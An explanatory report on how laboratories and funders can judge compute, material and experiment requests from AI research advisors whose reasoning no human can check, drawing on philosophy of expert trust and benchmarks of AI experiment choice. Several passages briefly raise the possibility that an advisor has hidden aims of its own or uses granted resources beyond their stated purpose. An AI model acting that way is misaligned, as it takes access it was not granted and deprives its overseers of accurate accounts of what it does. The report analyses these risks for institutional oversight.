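# Judging resource requests from AI advisors whose reasoning humans cannot check

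## What does an institution decide when an AI asks for resources?

Research funders usually rely on other people to judge proposals. A funding agency sends an application to reviewers in the same field, and a laboratory with a particle accelerator has a committee that allocates beam time. These arrangements work because somebody other than the applicant can follow the applicant's reasons. They may stop working when the applicant is an AI system that outperforms the specialists who would review its request. Such a system may ask for computing power, materials or an experiment and give an argument that no reviewer can assess, but the institution must still decide whether to grant the request.

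Few people have written about this decision as a whole, but parts of the problem are old. Philosophers have long asked when a layperson may trust an expert, and governments have approved very large science projects largely on the word of the scientists who wanted them.

### The advisor and its reasoning

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends what research to do and states what resources it would need, while people keep control of those resources. Most of today's candidates are agents. Google DeepMind's essay on AI in science, *Conjecture Machines* (2026), describes an agent as a system built on a language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI scientist" for an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out whole research projects with minimal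 human supervision. Even an AI scientist becomes an advisor when it has to ask for something it does not control, such as telescope time.

An advisor is superhuman in a domain if it does better than the best human experts on tasks there whose results people can score. Some systems already meet this standard in some domains. Google DeepMind reports that leading models outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two demanding tests of scientific and mathematical knowledge. Exam results are weak grounds for a funding decision, but a case from Stanford University is more relevant. Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two based on a literature review and decades of expertise, and Co-Scientist, an agent from Google DeepMind, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed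 any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth. Five drugs is a very small sample, and Google DeepMind chose which example to publicize. Still, if Peltz had relied on his own judgment alone, he would have tested only the two drugs that showed no benefit.

An AI advisor that outperforms humans at one task may not outperform them at the next. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), which considers how a national laboratory should choose among machine proposals, points to research on a "jagged" frontier, where AI assistance improves performance on one task and degrades it on a similar-looking one. An advisor could pick drugs better than any pharmacologist and still misjudge what the trial will cost, so institutions need to measure its skill at choosing experiments separately from its skill at estimating their costs.

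Reasoning is uncheckable when the people deciding, and the experts they can consult, cannot follow it well enough to judge. Sometimes the argument is too long. Some mathematicians complain of AI-generated proofs that are long and hard to parse, according to Google DeepMind, and the volume is growing. DeBardeleben describes a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Length is the mildest problem, because a person could still check any single step, and in mathematics a program can check them all, as it can for the many proofs in that collection that exist in the formal language Lean. No proof checker can confirm the premises of a request for instrument time, which concern how a material will behave or how long a machine will take.

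An argument can also be too alien for experts to check. They can see every step, but the steps rest on ideas that match nothing in their training. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) describes the work of the physicist Mario Krenn, who builds programs that look for insights and connections people have missed. Krenn speaks of a "space for all physics experiments" that contains a new microscope or gravitational wave detector somewhere. A design from such a search might work without resting on any concept physicists already have.

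Some AI advisors use reasoning that nobody can inspect. The research institute Data & Society describes AI systems in science as "epistemic black boxes" in its *Response to ASAP RFI Comment* (2025). Such an advisor may well give a short, clear explanation, but a reviewer learns little from it if a different computation produced the recommendation.

### Four claims in one request

In a resource request, an AI advisor says it needs compute, materials or an experiment to reach a stated result. Anyone who grants the request in full accepts four claims: that the result is worth having (value), that the plan will produce it (success), that this much is needed (amount), and that the resources will go only toward that result (use).

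A project can look good on speed and expense while its success is in doubt. The A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper needed a correction. A funder who looked only at speed and expense would have been delighted, because the doubts were all about success.

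Tomašev and colleagues warn of the opposite pattern, a sound plan with an unrealistic budget, where an AI's proposal is right in theory but infeasible in practice. In drug development, for example, a molecule may behave exactly as an advisor predicted and still need a decade of staged testing. One estimate they cite puts the full capitalised cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $2.6 billion. An advisor that asked for only enough money to synthesise the molecule would underestimate the budget by orders of magnitude, even if it were right about the chemistry.

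The claim about value can be false even when the other three are true, since a plan can deliver on time and on budget a result that nobody much needed. DeBardeleben notes that the experiment with the greatest information gain may do little for an urgent mission. The claim about use can also be the only false one. A computer cluster can produce the promised result and do other work in the same month, and a microbial culture grown for one study can be used in another.

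This matters because uncheckable reasoning does more harm to the claim of success, where the advisor is supposed to know more than the panel, than to the other three claims. DeBardeleben recalls that the physicist Alvin Weinberg treated the choice among competent, feasible projects as a question about what a society values, and a panel that cannot follow the physics may still know whether it wants the result. DeBardeleben would also have every experiment request explain why the measurement deserves facility time, which uncertainty is at stake, and how either outcome would change what happens next. That is a sensible minimum, but an advisor could meet it without addressing the claim about use.

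### Compute, materials and experiments

The harm from a mistaken grant depends on what the institution granted. Compute is the easiest resource to take back, because the laboratory can stop a run at any hour and reassign the machines, losing only the hours already used. DeBardeleben similarly argues that search can range widely inside a computer because mistakes there waste comparatively little, whereas admission to a facility commits resources that an institution cannot copy or recover as easily. But even if each mistake wastes little, a large enough run can cost as much as a building. Compute is also the most general of the resources, so an institution that grants it knows the least about what the recipient will do with it.

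Materials vary more. Some are scarce. Tomašev and colleagues mention rare earth elements such as neodymium and dysprosium, whose supply chain is highly concentrated and exposed to geopolitics. A laboratory can resell an unopened drum of metal but can't recover a sample consumed in an experiment. Other materials are dangerous, so a vial that costs a few hundred dollars may deserve more scrutiny than a million dollars of computer time. DeBardeleben lists hazardous materials among the things agents may come to need, and warns that unrestricted access could create unacceptable physical and security risks.

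Experiments vary the most in cost. At the low end, an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions in a few rounds while looking for a cheaper way to make proteins, according to Scientific American. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) estimates that a single X-ray experiment to determine one protein's structure can take years and cost roughly $100,000. Clinical trials and particle colliders cost far more. Experiments also use up things that money can't replace. Volunteers for trials are limited in number, and a bad treatment can injure them. A team that gets a week on an instrument in high demand takes that week from another team, and some observations can be made only once.

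### A request for $50 million

Suppose an AI advisor at a national laboratory asks for $50 million of compute and instrument time to find a material that survives an extreme environment. In DeBardeleben's illustration of such a campaign, agents generate ten thousand candidate compositions, simulations cut them to forty, the programme picks six to synthesise, and the instrument schedule has room for two. The advisor would use the compute for the simulations and the instrument time for the measurements.

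The advisor has done better than the laboratory's own specialists on smaller problems whose answers later became known. Its case for this campaign rests on a very long chain of simulations and a way of sorting materials that none of the specialists recognise. The director convenes a panel, then a second one from outside the laboratory. The panels find no mistakes, but they cannot say why the plan should work or why it needs $50 million rather than $5 million or $500 million. Their finding is weak evidence that the plan is sound, because they could not have found most of the mistakes it might contain. Other teams want the same instruments for experiments whose purpose everyone understands.

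The laboratory and its advisor are invented, but the scale is realistic. Scientific American reports that in December 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, opened a $47 million automated system from Ginkgo at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The system is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that would connect AI models with the national laboratories' facilities and data.

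The director could approve the request, refuse it, or pay for part of the plan and review the results. The laboratory can calculate how large that part should be. People remain responsible whichever option the director chooses, even if an AI system drafts the request and runs the campaign. DeBardeleben argues that consequential actions need a named owner in the institution, because an AI agent cannot be held accountable in the way a person or an institution can.

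### More ideas than tests

The pressure behind such requests is already visible. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

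These are self-reports, and Hall points out that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent users of AI. A larger limitation, which Codreanu described to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, is that the study did not look specifically at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though Codreanu suspected that many were worth considering. A growing queue is a reason to build laboratories if the ideas are good, and otherwise a reason to get better at rejecting them. The survey also asked about scientists' own backlogs, not about requests whose reasoning nobody can follow. It does support the view that many scientists now have more ideas than they can test, so somebody has to choose which ones to pursue.

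Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring research directions often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. They could easily go on to ask it what resources the investigation would need.

A Google DeepMind essay put the question to governments in July 2026. If agents propose the top hypotheses across an entire field, together with very expensive plans for testing them, it asks, "how should this fit into national funding strategies?" The essay doesn't answer, but it expects agents to make national budgets easier to understand by forcing funders to quantify the data and compute needed for progress on a given problem. The essay also calls for agents to expose their reasoning so that scientists can learn from it and intervene. When agents do this, a funder can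 proceed much as before. In the case of the $50 million request, the agent does not, so the funder knows exactly how much is being requested but can't follow the reasons for it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An institution that cannot check an AI's reasoning can err by funding a bad request or refusing a good one. Funding a bad request wastes money and keeps other teams from using the facility, and it may cause greater harm if the request involves dangerous materials. The institution can also repeat the error across projects. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a portfolio may look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. A laboratory that takes all its proposals from one advisor seems especially exposed to this risk.

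When an institution makes the second error, it loses whatever the refused work would have found. At Imperial College London, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade finding out how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and Google DeepMind reports that within two days the agent had ranked the team's unpublished explanation first of five. If a funder had received the same suggestion at the start of that decade and declined to test it because the reviewers were not persuaded, the refusal would have delayed the discovery by years without anyone knowing.

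Institutions may drift towards refusing too many requests, because a bad grant leaves a record and a person to blame, while a good request that was refused usually leaves little trace. Competition can push them the other way. Michael Witherell, the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the country needs "to go faster than China", and people in a race may be quick to believe an advisor that promises speed. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger at a given laboratory.

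Any simple rule will lead a laboratory either to refuse good requests or to grant bad ones. If it refuses everything its panels cannot follow, it will never waste money on an uncheckable request, but it will turn away every good one. If the advisor really is better than the laboratory's experts, those losses will grow as the advisor improves. If the laboratory instead grants whatever a successful advisor requests, it will discover a false claim only after it has used up the money, the sample or the instrument time.

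## When is it reasonable to rely on an expert one cannot check?

Patients take medicines whose chemistry they cannot explain, and juries rely on laboratory results that no juror could reproduce. Philosophers who study this kind of reliance have mostly asked whether a layperson may believe something because an expert says so. A director facing a $50 million request from an AI advisor has to answer that question first, but the answer will not settle whether to approve the request.

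### Believing without the reasons

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that she has studied the question for years. The layperson has not done the research behind the claim and lacks the training to do it, so they cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig calls this epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else's knowledge without having their reasons or being able to assess them.

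Hardwig's main argument is that refusing to rely on experts would be worse. People who insisted on checking everything for themselves would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because nobody has the time or talent to master more than a few subjects. And if it were irrational to believe experts, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known, which Hardwig finds paradoxical. He concludes that a layperson should normally adopt an expert's judgment because the expert gave it. The layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether those objections are any good.

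Hardwig makes an exception for evidence of bias or bad faith, such as an expert's stake in the outcome or refusal to admit a mistake. Such evidence matters more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the arguments regardless of the expert's motives.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, based on experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched millions of photographs and isolated 47 events involving a short-lived particle. Many of the authors could not have said where a given number in the paper came from. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

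Presumably, though, somebody on the team could explain each number. Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. With the $50 million request, the chain ends with the advisor, and no person can tell whether what it has is good evidence.

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) proposes that people rely on opaque AI the way laypeople rely on experts, even when the stakes are high. Most patients already can't check their doctor's reasoning. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so other signs might be enough. The extension from human experts to AI rests on argument, and the analogy has a gap. A patient who doubts one cardiologist can ask another, but no human colleague could expose the mistakes of an AI advisor that outperforms every human expert.

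### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. All his experts are human, so extending his work to AI again relies on argument.

An expert's arguments help least when the listener cannot check the reasoning. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can. A listener who cannot assess the esoteric premises may still learn from a debate, because an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than an opponent who rebuts none. But Goldman warns against judging by quickness and smoothness, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can show without knowing more. The warning seems even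 more apt for language models, which write fluently about almost anything. A panel could still question the advisor about the exoteric parts of its request, such as the price of an hour on an instrument. Wrong answers would count against the advisor, but right answers would be only weak evidence that it is right about the physics.

Agreement by other experts looks more promising, but Goldman shows that it can be worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. He demonstrates the point with Bayes' rule, by which evidence should change a belief according to how much likelier that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a plan will work, X the first expert's endorsement of it, and Y the second expert's. The two endorsements together have the strength

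P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor on the right is the strength of the first endorsement alone. The second factor measures how much more likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the plan is sound than when it is not. If the second expert is equally likely to agree in both cases, the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, even if he or she follows the first expert only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

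Suppose the director gives a plan a 20% chance of working, and an expert endorses 80% of plans that would work and 20% of plans that would not. The expert's endorsement raises the chance to 50%. If a second, equally accurate expert judges the plan independently and also endorses it, the chance rises to 80%. If the second expert only repeats the first one's endorsement, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many more experts do the same.

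A second expert can add support for a claim by investigating the question separately, for example with another experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons and finding no flaws. When the first expert is an AI advisor whose reasoning humans cannot check, human reviewers cannot do the second. A reviewer who endorses the $50 million plan because the advisor has been right before adds no support, however eminent the reviewer is, since they would have endorsed an unsound plan just as readily. Other AI systems may be able to follow the argument, but they may also share the advisor's errors.

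Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered methods and facts they themselves accept. An examination can therefore show that an advisor knows what its examiners know. It is much weaker evidence that the advisor is right on matters beyond their knowledge, which by definition include uncheckable requests. Goldman also thinks that if an expert has proved reliable, people may reasonably extend some trust to those the expert trained. A laboratory might reason similarly from one version of a model to the next, but this looks risky because developers can change a great deal between versions.

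An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He also suggests that whole research communities may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders when they compete for funding. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the other experts they might consult would share the bias. Any resource request invites this suspicion, since the party vouching for the plan receives the resources if the funder believes it. An AI advisor's developer may have a commercial interest in the grant, and the system may have aims of its own that a disclosure form would not reveal.

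Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about whether to trust an expert. A layperson who does not know the right answers seems unable to score an expert's past ones, but Goldman points out that a statement laypeople cannot check when it is made (an esoteric statement) can become one they can check later (an exoteric one). Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Likewise, someone who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can see that it runs again. Luck is also a poor explanation for an expert's success when there were very many possible answers, as when a doctor repeatedly picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands.

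Of the five sources, a track record carries over to AI most easily, because people can score the result without following the reasoning. In the liver fibrosis case, Peltz could see which drugs blocked the scarring without knowing why Co-Scientist had chosen them. But a track record supports some of the four claims in a request better than others. A laboratory usually finds out whether a plan succeeded, but rarely whether a tenth of the money would have been enough, because it runs each project only once. Even a long run of successes is limited as proof, especially if the new request is much larger than any before it.

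### How much weight should the verdict get?

Suppose the evidence favours the advisor, but the laboratory's specialists have their own reasons to doubt the plan. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons, a view known as preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI systems. Under Lange's alternative, the total-evidence view, users consider the system's output along with their other reasons and can give it great weight.

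The case for preemption rests on track records. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own judgment will make you less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the advisor is right about 90% of plans and the specialists about 70%, that sound and unsound plans are equally common, and that the advisor's errors are independent of the specialists'. When they disagree, the advisor is right 79% of the time. A laboratory that sometimes sides with its specialists will do worse than one that never does, unless it has some way of telling which disagreements the specialists are right about.

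The argument works if the only question is which answer to accept. But a funder also needs to know how confident to be, and the specialists' dissent lowers the chance that the advisor is right from 90% to 79%, even though the specialists are probably wrong. If success is worth $60 million to the laboratory and failure nothing, that reduces the expected return on the $50 million plan from $54 million to about $48 million. A director would therefore fund the plan only if she disregarded the specialists' opinion. A preemptionist could reply that the laboratory should measure the advisor's accuracy on disputed cases in the first place. That seems right, but it means using the specialists' opinion as evidence.

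The two views differ less when the reasoning is truly uncheckable. Specialists who cannot follow a plan may do no better than chance at predicting whether it will work, in which case their prediction should carry no weight on either view. They may still have good reasons of their own about the value of the result or the price of the equipment. So the dispute probably matters less for judging whether the plan will work than for judging the rest of the request.

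Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become more serious with AI. An authority may overlook something that the layperson knows, and a system's general success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and Lange thinks this is harder to notice with AI because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. That is too strong for today's language models, which often express doubt, although that doubt may not match their actual errors. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an AI's unexplained diagnosis also has no medical reasons for her conclusion, and over time she may lose the skill to notice when the system fails.

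None of this refutes the arithmetic, but the first objection limits where it applies. An average accuracy of 90% is a poor guide when the user has important information that the system lacks.

Lange's own rule is to defer by default, and to withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
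- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first and last conditions are the most useful for the $50 million request. The advisor proved itself on smaller problems, so the laboratory should ask whether a search for materials in an extreme environment still belongs to the same domain. A technician may know that an instrument gives bad readings at high temperatures, and the advisor may not have taken this into account. Lange suggests asking a system for an updated assessment in such cases, which takes almost no effort. The condition about rival authorities is less useful. A superhuman advisor may have no comparably reliable rival, and if it has one and they disagree, the condition implies only that the laboratory should hesitate.

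Somebody must also notice that all four conditions hold. Lange wrote in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, ongoing reliability checks, and a way for users to tell when not to defer. Accuracy has improved quickly since then, but better accuracy does not provide those checks.

### Instrument or expert?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem for science as a collective enterprise, rather than for one director deciding what to believe. Many philosophers since Hardwig have held that scientists who depend on one another need trust as well as reliance. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so scientists can trust only someone who is responsible for what they do. A biologist who uses a microscope she does not understand is trusting the people who designed it, because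 they understand it and can answer for it.

Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails for AI systems whose computations are too fast and complex for any human to grasp. Their developers do not fully understand them, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the results. She describes researchers who printed a small patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The researchers were not entirely sure why it worked.

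Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is far more opaque to them than any microscope. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, and science uses outside checks such as replication partly for that reason. On this view, developers can answer for an opaque system if they design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. The argument is persuasive about responsibility and fits DeBardeleben's demand for a named owner in the institution. But a parent's liability gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Similarly, a named owner has a motive to check the advisor, but the laboratory still needs to know whether those checks can find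 problems.

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) answers Koskinen with a counterexample. Scientists rely on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, even though its inner workings are opaque. Ortmann argues that they need strong empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the relevant context, and trustworthy researchers who carried out the tests properly, but that they don't need to trust the system itself or have anyone who understands everything it has learned. The chain of reliance can then end with people who have evidence about the system's performance, even if nobody has the evidence behind each prediction.

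AlphaFold2 is a favourable example because experimenters can determine a protein's structure by other means and compare it with the prediction. But *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova, 2024) points out that researchers largely take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build on them, for instance in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. This reliance may be reasonable when a system has passed many tests on similar proteins. A $50 million campaign may have no close precedent, so a laboratory would have much less of the kind of evidence that Ortmann requires.

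Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why past accuracy may not be enough. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave very differently in use. In some domains, extreme events are also fairly common, and no set of tests can include them all. Scientists have further grounds for trusting ordinary instruments. Radiation physically causes the electric charge that a Geiger counter detects. Galileo could improve his telescopes without knowing the optics, because light passes through a lens in the same way every time. No such physical process links a computer simulation's output to the world, but scientists know which equations the simulation solves and by what rules. A deep learning model offers neither kind of assurance, because its output depends on learned rules that nobody can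 state.

Relying on such a model is also unlike relying on an expert, according to Duede. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The physicist's belief is sound only because there is a proof that somebody can evaluate. Even if an AI model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them in that way. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, on grounds that fit neither instruments nor experts and that philosophers have yet to work out. Experiments on the models themselves are one promising source of such grounds.

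Duede and Ortmann may disagree less than they seem to. Ortmann asks for proven reliability in a given context, and Duede worries that nobody can tell where that context ends. This is a small concern for a protein that resembles thousands of tested ones, but a large one for a material unlike any the advisor has worked on.

Other philosophers dispute whether AI systems should be called experts. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be a genuine expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. They argue that a person who makes such a system their own can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. It is unclear whether a laboratory could form such a hybrid with an advisor whose reasoning none of its staff can follow. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts,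 and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with experts against recent criticism by Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that being an instrument does not rule out being an expert.

That last suggestion makes practical sense, because either label alone would lead a funder to neglect something. A laboratory that treats its advisor as an instrument will calibrate it and record the range in which it works, but won't ask about its motives. If the laboratory treats the advisor as an expert, it will ask about motives, but it may also assume that skill at one problem implies competence at the next, which is much less safe with AI than with a human specialist.

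### From accepting advice to granting resources

A director who is convinced that a plan will work has accepted only one of the four claims. William Bugg, a physicist on the 99-author experiment, told Hardwig that he was confident in the team's measurement of how long the particles last. He also expected another group to get considerably better results within three years, and the paper to lose its general interest within five. A funder could have accepted everything Bugg said about the physics and still asked whether to wait for a better technique.

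Money spent on one plan is also unavailable for others. At 90% confidence, the $50 million plan with a $60 million payoff gains the laboratory $4 million on average. A $5 million experiment with a one-in-five chance of the same payoff gains $7 million on average. The director can therefore believe the advisor completely and still be right to fund the smaller experiment, even though it will probably fail.

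A grant is also harder to reverse than a belief, and it depends on the advisor's claim about how it will use the resources. That claim is about what the advisor will do, while its record of correct predictions is evidence of what it knows. Hardwig treated bad faith as an exception to the rule that laypeople should defer to experts, but a director who grants the request would be assuming good faith, among other things.

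## How well do AI systems choose experiments and estimate their cost?

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well AI systems choose what to test and predict the resources the work will need. Their results bear on three of the four claims in a resource request: value, success and amount. None of the groups tested the fourth claim, that the system will use the resources only for the stated purpose, and none studied anything on the scale of a $50 million request. Most of the experiments took hours on a single chip and were in AI research, where a computer can run an experiment and score it.

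### Choosing experiments when results come back quickly

The best evidence in favour of AI advisors concerns the claim of success. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed research problem and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. Good programming can make up for a poor choice of experiment, so they split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and reads a report on the outcome. The Coder, the same model in every run, writes and runs the code. Human experts replaced the Researcher in some runs, using the same Coder.

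The eight tasks include selecting data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They tested 20 models, most six times on every task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. That score is the worse of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

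The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

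Other researchers found similar results with older models. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5 received the data and code from five published papers, but not the papers' own methods. It improved on the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the human researchers' published solution. The agent managed time badly and was overconfident about weak hypotheses.

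When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models have become much faster at reaching a given result, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly. For a funder, a high multiplier is mainly a reason to expect that a model's plan will need less compute than a human's.

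Jaffe and Sherburn warn that they designed the tasks to give quick feedback. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the score is a reliable guide to progress, which is often not true in research. To test how much this matters, they hid the scoring method and the validation data from the models on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had not worked under the same restriction.

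The best human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. But Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A laboratory should therefore be wary when an advisor cites a small improvement to justify a large request.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a related skill, predicting results, by asking models what score each of 1,173 experiments from these runs would get. Perfect prediction was impossible because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would not change and the lowest possible error. Such predictions are useful for ordering a queue of experiments that need few resources, but they are a weak basis for skipping an experiment.

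### Choosing experiments at the laboratory bench

AI agents did much worse on decisions from biology laboratories. For *LabBench* (2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon built 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records available when a laboratory had to choose its next step, but not the laboratory's conclusions or decision. The agent then had to commit to a next step, which graders compared with the laboratory's decision using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. Each agent attempted each task only once.

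The agents were better at interpreting evidence than at acting on it. On average, they met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off a strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the cells to die. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second.

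Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing attention to evidence the agent already had. In the cell-death task, the sentence told the agent to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. With these hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right. This suggests that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it, and that a review panel could help by asking similar questions even when it cannot follow the whole argument. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, while a panel would have to guess which question to ask.

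The results also bear on whether a laboratory can use one AI system to check another. All five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria (45%). If they had failed independently, with the same average scores, all five would have missed about 15%. Some criteria are probably harder than others, which would explain part of the difference. But in one task all five agents chose the same wrong laboratory condition for the same reason, so a director who consulted all of them would have seen them agree on a mistake.

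### Why the two results differ

Opus 5.5 beat the experts on one test and met two-fifths of the criteria on the other, so a difference in models cannot explain the different results.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people, but Reilly and colleagues give no human score, and a biologist from another laboratory might also miss many of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, which lowers scores. They treated the laboratory's decision as the right answer, so an agent would have lost marks for proposing a better experiment. This is a more serious problem for judging a superhuman advisor. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for customers, so it benefits if people believe that current agents need them.

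The speed of feedback probably matters more. A Researcher in TasteVal that chooses badly can see the result, usually within hours, and try something else, whereas an agent in LabBench has to be right the first time. The multiplier fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring, which also suggests that feedback matters.

In two months, an OpenAI agent working in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier result from a Stanford laboratory, according to Scientific American. The agent could use the numerical results of each round of experiments in the next. The Stanford researchers did not have the same robots and the same number of attempts, so the comparison does not show that the agent chose experiments better than they would have. The result does suggest that laboratory work does not in itself prevent an AI system from choosing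 useful experiments.

Feedback from experiments also has limits. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically tested language models' ideas and gave the models the results. The models found some useful methods, but their progress usually levelled off early. Training a model on the results improved its ideas on average but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

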